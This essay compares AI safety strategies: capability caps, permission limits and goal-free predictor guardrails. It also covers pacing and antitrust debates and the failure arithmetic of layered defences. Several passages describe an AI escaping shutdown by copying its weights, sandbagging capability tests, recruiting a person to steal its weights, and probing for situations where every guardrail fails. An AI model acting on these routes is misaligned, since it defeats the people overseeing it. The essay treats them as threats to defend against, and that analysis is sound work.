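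Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and called for slower progress in capabilities. The essay proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law made this difficult.
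- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify them.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

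The effect on dangerous capabilities is probably much smaller. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate that delaying pretraining postpones these capabilities by only two to three days, or about an hour and a half for each day of delay, because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model behind the estimate understates the effect, but only slightly.

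Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use any new frontier model for capabilities research during the first 14 days after training it. This restricts what the model may do, although its purpose is to slow the growth of capability. Amodei suggested that the law should require 60 to 90 days at first. Forecasters have estimated the effect of both periods if companies kept to them while AI was rapidly speeding up its own development:

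| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (AI Futures Project) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (AI Futures Project) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months, for 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is short because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. In September Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" for work on alignment. If the delay grew in proportion to the waiting period, gaining one year would take a waiting period of nearly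 six months.

All these figures depend on one model of how AI speeds up AI research, and Lifland calls the uncertainty high. But by every estimate, the 14-day wait, if it lasted, would matter more than the six-week delay. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's offer to a driver slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop.

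Outsiders also had trouble judging what the delay meant. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would now spend its computing power on the later stages of training. Somebody replied that an employee would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had complained more generally to Fortune (2026) about earlier temporary slowdowns, asking for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" to replace ad hoc decisions.

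### The antitrust dispute

In the example with enmity of 0.5, each developer should promise to hold back if the other does. Competition law makes such a promise risky. On 18 September, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of the subscriptions (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

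The plaintiffs say the coordination mostly took place on 12 September, when Amodei published the first essay and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with it. They do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, as Anthropic did with its November delay.

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead explains that courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they condemn some agreements automatically, and a deal between competitors to limit output is a standard example. A joint pause looks much like such a deal. Safety might not be a defence. When an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Act.

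The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, there is little legal risk but also little assurance. A formal agreement carries the most risk, and separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between. The features that would make a pause work, such as commitments, notification, verification and penalties, are also evidence of an agreement. A company that lost in court could owe three times the damages.

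The other strategies may be easier to defend. An agreement to use the same guardrail, or to require human approval for certain actions, would change what companies sell without stopping them from making better models. Such an agreement could still face a challenge if it kept useful products off the market.

A statute requiring the restrictions would largely remove the antitrust problem, since a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its competitors. Amodei asked only that the government mediate talks between companies "or at least enable" them. Felstead favours a narrow mechanism for safety agreements and opposes a general exemption, which companies could use as cover for ordinary collusion.

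### Promises that depend on rivals

Felstead reports that Anthropic, in its June essay, said it expected to hold back its own work if its closest rivals did the same and others could check that they had. This is the right strategy at an enmity of 0.5, but it takes effect only after somebody has built a way to verify the rivals' restraint. A sceptic quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* doubted that the essay was a genuine call to slow down.

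A condition can also loosen a company's rules. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Such a clause keeps a careful company from falling behind its competitors with no gain in safety. But if every company had one, the least careful developer could set off a series of cuts to safeguards, much like the gradual loss of safety that Armstrong and colleagues describe.

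Other promises depend on the company's own situation. OpenAI has pledged to pause development at the "critical" level of risk until it can build better controls. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought a security incident in July might have crossed that threshold, though OpenAI had not confirmed this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In both cases, the company that would lose by stopping also decides whether the condition applies.

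### Ways to bind everyone

Regulation imposes the same restrictions on every company in a country, so none loses ground to a domestic rival by obeying. Regulators can enforce a capability limit by controlling chips and approving training runs, and they can require large providers to restrict what their systems do. Rules about goals are harder to enforce because the evidence about a system's goals is weaker. Lifland supports giving the government power to block dangerous models, but expects disputes about which models are dangerous and prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research.

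National rules do not bind foreign developers, which is the reason for a treaty such as the one MIRI has drafted. How much a country can do without a treaty depends on how much time safety research needs. Lifland expects it to need many years, far longer than the US lead over China, and would pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States was serious about a deal. Under this plan, if talks failed and China raced ahead, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also estimates that the US lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A delay of a year or two would use up that lead unless China also slowed down, either by agreement or because export controls kept it from getting advanced chips.

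One country can deter another without an agreement by threatening to sabotage its AI project if it goes too far. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang named this idea "mutual assured AI malfunction" in 2025. In the two-developer example with enmity of 1, A gains by cheating if B holds back, because 0.60 is more than 0.475. If B could destroy A's project with probability *d*, A would expect only (1 − *d*) × 0.60 from cheating, which would leave A worse off once *d* exceeded about 21%. An unreliable threat might therefore be enough to deter A.

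That calculation leaves out mistakes and retaliation. A country could start a war over a secret project that didn't exist, or notice a real one too late to stop it. Sabotage also needs a physical target, such as a huge data centre. Restrictions on what a model is permitted to do offer no such target, and satellite images cannot show whether a model has goals. Deterrence can therefore support a capability limit but can do little for affordance restriction or goal removal, and it will work less well as training needs fewer chips.

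Liability makes companies pay for harm they cause. It suits affordance restriction best, because a court can ask why an agent had access to the account it emptied. Aguirre's proposal would also encourage developers to build passive systems by exempting those systems from strict liability. Amodei wants to keep existing fault-based liability but does not think it is enough alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees because the incentives "do not line up".

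One reason is that a company cannot pay more than it owns, and nobody could sue it after a disaster that killed everyone. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. Society should be willing to spend up to $100 billion to remove that risk, but the company can lose at most its own value, so its expected loss is only $5 billion.

Compulsory insurance would make companies pay for part of the risk in advance. If a limit on an agent's permissions cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion claim from 2% to 1%, the insurer would save an expected $10 million a year and could offer a lower premium. Insurers can set premiums this way for common losses such as faulty purchases or data breaches, but they have no record from which to price a loss of control, and no insurer could pay for one.

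| Route | Capability limit | Affordance restriction | Goal removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Strong, through chips and training approvals | Strong for large providers, weak for private copies | Possible through training audits, with weaker evidence |
| Treaty | Strongest for large training runs | Weak, because permissions can change in minutes | Weak, because inspectors would need access to training |
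| Deterrence | Possible for large, visible sites | Very weak | Very weak |
| Liability | Weak, because payment comes after the harm | Strong for harm that a court can trace | Indirect, if passive systems face lighter rules |
| Insurance | Weak, because there are no past losses to price | Strong for common losses | Indirect, if insurers lower premiums for guardrails |

### Whether others follow a leader

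The November essay calls Amodei's case for acting first a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Amodei reports that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. A leading company can apply this pressure more strongly because more people want to work for it. It can also show that a company can adopt a restriction and still compete, which its rivals may not know.

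Some events in 2026 fit this account. After Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, a White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that on the day Amodei announced the training delay, OpenAI's leaders published an essay proposing limits on how intelligent AI should become. But OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after a failure of its own safeguards, so it was not responding to Anthropic's delay.

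Mowshowitz objects that a company has to stay near the front to lead by example, and that this encourages its rivals to build superintelligence faster as well as more carefully. If even the best safety practices are inadequate, the extra care doesn't justify the extra speed. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field and that a company can set an example from second place, which weakens the case for staying in front.

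Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why anyone should let the industry regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for a slowdown. A slowdown that preserves companies' relative positions benefits the leader. This gives rivals a reason to suspect the proposal, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

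The record of AI companies accepting restrictions that could put them at a disadvantage is discouraging. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI companies to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but Felstead notes that no company paused, since none could be confident that the others would follow. However, the request came from outside the companies, so it did not test whether others would follow if a leading company paused first.

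Companies seem most likely to imitate practices that barely slow them down, such as admitting evaluators or publishing risk reports. These practices can still make larger restrictions possible, because evaluators inside every company could confirm that a joint slowdown was real. If a company delays long enough to lose its lead, a rival that expects to profit has little reason to delay too without a law or a verified agreement.

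## Which catastrophes each strategy covers

Even a restriction that binds every developer may do nothing about some kinds of harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's safety plan (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), sorts harms by who is at fault. It counts a harm as structural only if changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. On that definition, no strategy can do much about structural risk if only one developer adopts it.

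The table shows how much each strategy would help if developers adopted it widely:

| | Misuse | Misalignment | Structural risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limit | Strong against abilities that no model has yet, weak against existing ones | Strong if the cap is low enough and holds | Partial, because existing systems can still replace people |
| Affordance restriction | Strong against outsiders, weak against insiders and private copies | Partial, because a system can still act through people | Partial, and only while competitors accept the same limits |
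| Goal removal | Weak, because the user supplies the goal | Strong for the system itself if training succeeds, but no help against other people's agents | Weak, because predictions can replace human judgement |

### Misuse

Goal removal helps least against misuse because a malicious user already has a goal, and often money and equipment too. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues warn that people could use Scientist AI to design biological weapons, improve explosives or write propaganda to influence an election. A government could use the system's predictions of how voters respond to the media to suppress opponents. They propose a guardrail against such requests but add that technical measures cannot solve the problem without laws and treaties.

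The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers took a tool designed to make molecules less toxic and, with trivial changes, used it to make them more toxic. The same knowledge served both purposes, and people chose which one to pursue.

A cap can prevent misuse without anyone having to identify the attackers, because a model cannot give help that is beyond its ability. Google DeepMind uses the same reasoning when it argues that a model without the skill needed for a certain misuse needs no safeguards against it. But a cap at today's frontier comes too late for some skills. One study in the international report found that OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments.

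A limit on training compute would probably also miss many specialised biological tools, which can be dangerous without being large. The international report cites a study that found high potential for misuse in 23% of the best-performing tools. Of these, 61.5% were fully open source, so about one in seven of the best tools was both risky and free for anyone to modify. Another study found that only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards.

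Restricted access lets trusted scientists keep using a dangerous ability that a cap would remove for everyone. Suppose one person in 100,000 would use a model to make a weapon. Among a million public users, the chance that at least one would do so is over 99.99%. If the developer admits only 10,000 people, the chance falls to 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, even if its background checks catch nobody. Good checks would lower it further.

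A thief who steals a restricted model gets all its abilities, but a stolen capped model is still weak. A cap is therefore safer for abilities that would be disastrous in the hands of even one attacker. Restricted access is the better choice for abilities that defenders need, provided that the developer can keep the weights secure.

### Misalignment

Bengio and colleagues write in the international report that an AI system could escape human control only if it had sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully and a deployment environment that gave it the opportunity. These conditions closely match the three factors of intelligence, goals and affordances. But Bengio chaired the report, so the match is not independent support for the framework.

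A capability cap blocks plans that need more ability than the system has. To survive a shutdown, for example, a system might have to rent computers, copy itself onto them and avoid detection. Models available in 2025 could not reliably pass the identity checks for renting computers, and failing one essential step can stop the plan. A cap does less to prevent harm that takes little skill, such as a mediocre agent shutting down a power grid it already controls.

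Affordance restriction can deny a system that control. A customer-service chatbot has no way to rent computers or copy its own weights, but the same model might do both if a company gave it access to cloud servers. The main remaining route to control is through people. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help steal its weights, which combines misalignment with misuse.

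Goal removal is meant to keep a system from having an unwanted aim. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location, so it had learned the wrong goal. A predictor with the same training might wrongly report that the coin was still in the old location, but it would not go anywhere, and a person could check the answer.

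The safety bound for LawZero's Predictor covers only misalignment in which harmful goals arise inside the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, questions designed to trick the system, and a prior or dataset engineered to produce harmful answers. The bound also doesn't cover agents that people build around the Predictor, or interactions between several Predictors. A company could therefore satisfy every assumption behind the bound and still sell a product that helps a poisoner, misjudges a rare disease or becomes part of a dangerous agent.

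Honest mistakes are a fourth category in Google DeepMind's plan. An agent running a power grid might overload a line because it does not know that the line needs repair. Making AI more capable is one remedy, but a capability limit would prevent it. Keeping AI away from decisions with extreme stakes and introducing it gradually are also remedies, and both are affordance restrictions. Removing the agent's goals would not help if a human operator relied on the same wrong estimate of how much the line could carry. Shah and colleagues expect mistakes to cause severe harm much less often than misuse or misalignment, because ordinary testing works well when nobody is trying to defeat it.

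### Structural risk without disobedient machines

People could also lose control even if no AI system seeks power or disobeys its owner. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. In the US, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, less money would reach workers, and companies would have less reason to produce what workers want.

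A government that taxed AI profits instead of wages would also depend less on its citizens, as some states that live on oil revenue already do. Replacing human soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, with perfectly obedient machines would remove that check. Aligning each system with its owner's wishes does not solve this problem, and makes it worse when the systems replace soldiers.

Systems without goals could also displace people, though probably from fewer jobs. A bank could replace its loan officers with a predictor of defaults and a short program that approves every low-risk application. Ministers could use a predictor to identify the policy that would raise growth most, then adopt it without much debate. People may also lose the skills they would need to take the work back. AI diagnostic aids need no goals, but in one clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI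 was about 6% lower after several months of using one.

A cap would limit how many kinds of work AI could take over. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment, which it criticises, assume uninterrupted progress in AI. But under a cap, companies could still find new uses for the systems they already had. The international report cites an estimate that AI could perform or assist with tasks in about 60% of jobs in advanced economies. So far, studies in Denmark and the United States have found no effect on overall employment, although others have found fewer jobs for young workers in the most exposed occupations.

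Affordance restriction can keep people in important roles. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting AI autonomy in some fields and restricting what AI systems may own. A law might require a human judge to decide every case. Kulveit and colleagues expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value people lose by following a rule, the more they gain by evading it. Countries that kept people in charge could also fall behind those that did not.

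Human approval can become a formality too. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A judge who received 200 draft rulings a day might sign nearly all of them.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power does not by itself amount to catastrophe, and that one must also explain how that power becomes harmful and why people cannot correct it. It is reasonable to ask the same of gradual disempowerment. Kulveit's group answers that people's means of correcting the problem weaken together. Strikes lose their force when machines can do the work, and companies can spend their profits on lobbying against new rules. If the state replaced lost wages with payments, people would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

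These mechanisms would make a late correction difficult, but voters might act earlier, and Kulveit's group believes that people can still intervene. The case for structural catastrophe is therefore plausible but less complete than the case that AI could make some people much less influential.

### Who gains power under each strategy

A low enough cap on AI capabilities would prevent the most extreme concentration of power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns that the first group to build superintelligence could forcibly stop every other AI programme and make its dominance permanent.

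A cap could also keep small leads from growing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that when growth keeps speeding up, a country that is slightly ahead pulls further away even if its rivals follow the same path. Suppose that a country's output after *t* years is 1/(10 − *t*), and that a rival is one year ahead on the same curve. The ratio of their outputs is

(10 − *t*) ÷ (9 − *t*).

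The rival's output is 11% higher at the start and 100% higher after eight years. With ordinary exponential growth, the gap would stay at 11%.

However, a rule that limited only public releases could make the concentration of power worse. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers use their unrestricted access to an unreleased system to gain power. To prevent this, a cap has to cover training and internal use. It also has to apply to governments, since an exempt state laboratory would have more capable AI than anyone else.

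Confinement has a similar weakness, because only the operators receive the system's answers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-enabled coups* that senior officials with exclusive access to superhuman planning, persuasion or hacking could gather enough power to stage a coup. Even a sealed system that cannot command troops could advise a general on which officers to replace first.

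One recommended remedy is to share frontier systems with several parties, which conflicts with keeping dangerous abilities within a small group. The earlier calculation, in which fewer users meant less risk, treats all users alike, but a head of state could do far more harm than a stranger with the same answers from the system. Giving access to institutions that can check each other, such as a legislature and the courts, would reduce the danger from insiders without opening the system to the public.

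Forethought, the research organisation that published the coup study, also warns of AI systems with hidden loyalties and of AI workforces loyal only to a leader. Goal removal helps with both. A hidden loyalty is a kind of goal, so a successfully trained Predictor should not have one. Somebody could still bias its answers by tampering with the data, however. A system that only answers questions cannot replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. But it can advise the people giving the orders, and whoever owns it could switch off the guardrail for their own questions.

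### Disagreement about which risk matters most

Researchers rank these dangers differently. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues focus on loss of control because it could end in human extinction, even though its probability is uncertain. Other experts consider that outcome implausible, either because they believe AI will never have the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

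Google DeepMind's plan deals with misuse and misalignment but leaves structural risks aside, because they often require new norms and institutions that a developer cannot create alone. This gives a company reason to work on other problems first, but structural risks could still be large. Kulveit's group thinks gradual disempowerment could also lead to extinction. It quotes a 2024 estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch, who sees an additional 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AGI and die out as a result. The figure is a personal judgement, but anyone who shared it would find goal removal badly incomplete.

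Reducing one risk can increase another. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that a misaligned AGI might take over, while an aligned one would give its controllers enough power to do so themselves. Many techniques that make AI more obedient probably also make it easier to misuse, because an unreliable system is less useful to a dictator. Goal removal has a milder version of this problem, because an honest predictor is more useful than a deceptive one to anyone planning harm. Capability limits largely avoid it, since a weaker system is less dangerous whether or not it obeys.

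A simple calculation shows how much the choice of strategy depends on this ranking. Suppose that goal removal would eliminate 80% of the risk from misalignment and 10% of the risk from misuse, that affordance restriction would eliminate half of each, and that neither would affect structural risk. If misalignment makes up a share *m* of the combined risk from misalignment and misuse, goal removal is the better choice when

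0.8*m* + 0.1(1 − *m*) > 0.5,

which means that *m* must be more than about 57%. Even if goal removal eliminated misalignment completely, *m* would have to exceed 44%. On these figures, someone who expects misuse by terrorists and dictators to make up more than about 56% of the combined risk would choose affordance restriction, however well LawZero's training worked.

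## Combining the three as layers of defence

A developer who cannot tell whether misuse or misalignment is the greater danger can combine affordance restriction and goal removal, and limit the system's capabilities as well. Safety engineers call this defence in depth, which means using several protections, each meant to be enough by itself, so that an accident happens only when all of them fail at once.

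Suppose that a hospital uses an AI agent to maintain its computers, with three layers of protection:

1. The hospital chooses an agent that fails tests of advanced hacking, although stronger agents are on sale.
2. Ordinary software lets the agent read error logs and install updates on a list of servers, and refuses every other request.
3. A non-agentic guardrail, such as LawZero's Predictor, estimates the probability that each permitted action will cause harm, and the surrounding software blocks actions above a set threshold.

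### One decision by the guardrail

The agent proposes to install a security update at noon on the server that holds patient records. The server is on the list, so the request reaches the guardrail, which follows three steps that Bengio and colleagues set out in 2025.

It first considers the plausible readings of the safety rule. "Do not disrupt care" could forbid any interruption of the records system, or only one that lasts more than an hour. It then estimates the probability that the action would violate the rule under at least one reading. If the chance of a long interruption is 0.2% and the chance of any interruption is 0.5%, that probability is 0.5%, because the second figure already includes long interruptions. Finally, it compares the probability with the threshold.

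The right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability of harm, *H* the cost of the harm and *c* the cost of blocking a harmless action. Allowing the action costs *pH* on average, and blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*c*. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

*p* > *c* ÷ (*c* + *H*).

Suppose that blocking a harmless update wastes $50 of a technician's time. If an interruption costs $5,000, the threshold is about 1% and the update goes ahead. If an interruption costs $100,000, the threshold is 0.05% and the guardrail blocks the update.

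In one month, the guardrail assesses 10,000 proposed actions. It gives 9,000 of them a 0.01% risk of causing an interruption, 800 a risk of 0.5%, 150 a risk of 4% and 50 a risk of 20%. If these estimates are accurate, about 21 of the actions would cause an interruption.

| Block actions above | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions missed | Monthly cost at $5,000 per interruption | Monthly cost at $100,000 per interruption |
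|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 980 | 0.9 | $53,500 | $139,000 |
| 1% | 184 | 4.9 | $33,700 | $499,200 |
| 10% | 40 | 10.9 | $56,500 | $1,092,000 |
| No guardrail | 0 | 20.9 | $104,500 | $2,090,000 |

The 0.1% threshold blocks five times as many harmless actions as the 1% threshold, and is worth using only if an interruption costs more than about $10,000. Even then, the hospital should expect about 11 interruptions a year. In their 2026 safety paper, Bengio and colleagues mention one remedy, a running risk budget that would make the guardrail stricter as the total risk grew, but they leave the details to future work.

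Blocking can also be the more dangerous choice. If attackers had a 0.8% chance of disrupting the records system through the unrepaired flaw, blocking an update with a 0.5% risk would make the hospital less safe. LawZero's rule allows for this by comparing the log-odds of harm with and without the action. Here the update lowers them from −4.82 to −5.29, so it would go ahead. But the hospital has to choose in advance a reasonably safe default for when the guardrail blocks something.

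A refusal need not be final. *AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later* (Lu and Bengio, 2026) lists other responses, such as adding controls, asking for a revised plan, referring the decision to a person or switching to a safe fallback. For example, the agent might propose making a backup and then installing the update at three in the morning. If that cut the risk to 0.04%, the update would pass even the strictest threshold above.

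### Why the guardrail has to keep up with the agent

Bengio's group requires a guardrail to be "at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards", because a more capable agent could get around it. An agent that understood the hospital's software better than the guardrail did could write an update with a hidden flaw, and the guardrail would report a low risk because it had not recognised the flaw.

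This requirement conflicts with a general cap on capability. If the same cap applied to every system, a guardrail could match any legal agent but might be too weak to guard against one secretly built above the cap. A low cap could also prevent developers from building the guardrail at all. According to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025), LawZero planned to start with open-source models and scale up. The limits on training compute in MIRI's draft agreement would eventually block that scaling unless the coalition made an exception.

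Exempting guardrails from the cap would solve that problem, but an exempt predictor would be the most dangerous model for a thief to steal, because a short program can turn a predictor into an agent.

A better compromise might be to cap agents' capabilities at the level of the best guardrail that has passed inspection. The cap would probably restrict companies immediately, because guardrails trained like Scientist AI are likely to be weaker than ordinary models. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, expect such systems to remain substantially less capable for the foreseeable future. Companies would then have a commercial reason to improve guardrails, since better ones would let them sell stronger agents. But regulators would have to compare the abilities of two very different kinds of system, and nobody can yet put a reliable upper bound on either.

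### The arithmetic of layers

If three layers each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1³, or 0.1%, of the time. The result changes greatly if a common cause accounts for half of each layer's failures. That cause then disables all three layers at once 5% of the time. In the other 95% of cases, each layer fails by itself about 5.3% of the time, so a triple failure is very rare. The total is

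0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.05,

or about 5%, which is 50 times the figure for independent layers.

| Share of each layer's failures from a common cause | Two layers fail together | Three layers | Ten layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% | 0.00000001% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Adding more layers of the same kind helps very little once the layers share many of their failures. Suppose each layer has a 10% chance of failing, and half of that chance comes from a common cause that defeats every layer at once. The chance that all the layers fail is then about 5%, and going from three layers to ten lowers it by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. Halving the chance of the common cause would lower it to about 2.5%.

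These figures also assume that failures coincide only by chance. An agent with a harmful goal could look for a situation in which all three layers fail. If all three fail in 0.1% of situations and the agent can examine 1,000 before acting, it has a 63% chance of finding at least one such situation. Low failure rates are therefore better evidence of safety against accidents than against a capable opponent.

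### What could make all three layers fail

Some causes could weaken all three layers of the hospital's system at once:

| Common cause | Cap on ability | Permissions | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is more intelligent than tests showed | The agent is already above the cap | It finds software flaws that give it more access | It plans harm that the guardrail does not foresee |
| Shared training data | The agent has read about the tests and can underperform | A similar model wrote the permission software, with flaws the agent can recognise | The guardrail has the same blind spots as the agent |
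| One developer's incentives | The company raises the cap to match a rival | It grants more access to please customers | It raises the threshold so that fewer actions fail |
| One mistaken forecast | Regulators set the cap too high | The hospital tightens permissions too late | The training data contain no evidence of a new danger |

Different organisations could run the three layers, which would reduce the effect of any one company's incentives. A guardrail trained on different data would be less likely to share the agent's blind spots. Bengio's group also suggests using a second Scientist AI to guard the first when the stakes are high. The second system would catch occasional random errors, but two systems with the same design and data would probably make many of the same mistakes.

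Greater intelligence is the hardest cause of catastrophe to remove because it helps an agent get around every other protection. In a combined system, a capability cap therefore also makes the permissions and the guardrail more reliable, as long as the cap holds.

### Which alignment methods fail together

Dung and Mai checked seven AI safety methods against seven conditions that could make them fail, including a sudden jump in capability, early deception by the model and collusion between systems. Their analysis is theoretical, and they call their conclusions tentative.

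Training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one all fit easily into current training, but they share almost all the same weaknesses. Each depends on feedback about a model's outputs, so each can fail if judging an answer is hardly easier than producing it. A company that used all three could appear to have three layers of defence while having little more than one.

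Unlike every other method in the comparison, Scientist AI does not depend on a model generalising well from alignment training. Its main weakness is its "safety tax", the performance or money that developers give up for safety, since companies may choose a stronger system instead. Dung and Mai's summary table marks capability jumps as unclear for Scientist AI, but their text counts them as a weakness. They argue that agency might emerge in any sufficiently capable system, and that even a chatbot without goals might manipulate people or help someone misuse it.

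They conclude that researchers should often prefer a method with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one with common weaknesses. Suppose an existing layer fails 10% of the time. A second layer that fails 5% of the time, and only when the first one does, leaves a 5% chance that both fail. A layer that fails 20% of the time for unrelated reasons leaves only a 2% chance.

Dung and Mai do not assess permissions or capability caps as layers, but their analysis bears on both. They leave out external controls on AI systems to keep their comparison focused, but consider them promising additions because they differ so much from the seven methods. They give a ban on building AI beyond the 2010 level as an example of a safety tax too high for people to accept. But they also think political control over the pace of development could be enormously valuable, because a capability jump could defeat most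 of the methods.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, apply the layer model to humanity as a whole. They describe four ways in which people could survive AI over the next few thousand years:

- Scientific barriers prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
- Humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
- Powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
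- People reliably detect and disable any system that would try.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Destruction here includes a permanent loss of human autonomy as well as extinction. If each has a 50% chance of success after the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

This calculation does not assume that the layers fail independently, because each estimate already supposes that the earlier layers have failed. Shared causes of failure should still lower the estimated chances of success for the later layers. Cappelen and colleagues point out that a conflict between people and AI systems would make it harder both to give the systems good goals and to control them. If the chance of successful control fell to 20% for this reason, the chance of destruction would rise to 0.5³ × 0.8, or 10%.

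A capability limit corresponds to the ban, while permissions and guardrails support the fourth story. Goal removal fits less neatly but is closest to the third story, because it also aims to change what a system would try to do.

The long time span makes the fourth story especially demanding. Even if a set of layers had only a 0.1% chance of all failing together each year, the chance of this happening at least once in 3,000 years would be about 95%. A ban would also have to last, but if it did, the other layers would not have to contain a dangerous system every year.

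### Whether layers breed false confidence

People may take less care with each layer if they expect the others to catch its mistakes. Suppose a company with three layers lets the failure rate of each rise from 10% to 30%. If the failures are independent, all three layers fail together 2.7% of the time, which is better than one careful layer. If a common cause accounts for half of each layer's failures, all three fail together about 15.5% of the time, and the company would have been safer with a single layer that failed 10% of the time.

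A layer can also work so well that nobody notices the danger. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody restricts AI development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the technology had failed in 2030, the loss of the city might have led to a ban. This differs from the earlier argument that safety measures raise the stakes of failure, because here the harm comes from losing a warning. Cappelen and colleagues do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing any particular accident may hardly change the chance of a ban.

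Safety engineers usually reply that operators should test each layer as if the others did not exist, and investigate every failure that a later layer catches. Dung and Mai give the example of nuclear power, which requires reliable plants and also surveillance and emergency plans in case they fail. In the hospital, the strict guardrail would stop about 20 harmful actions a month. Each would be evidence that the agent had proposed something harmful and the permissions had allowed it.

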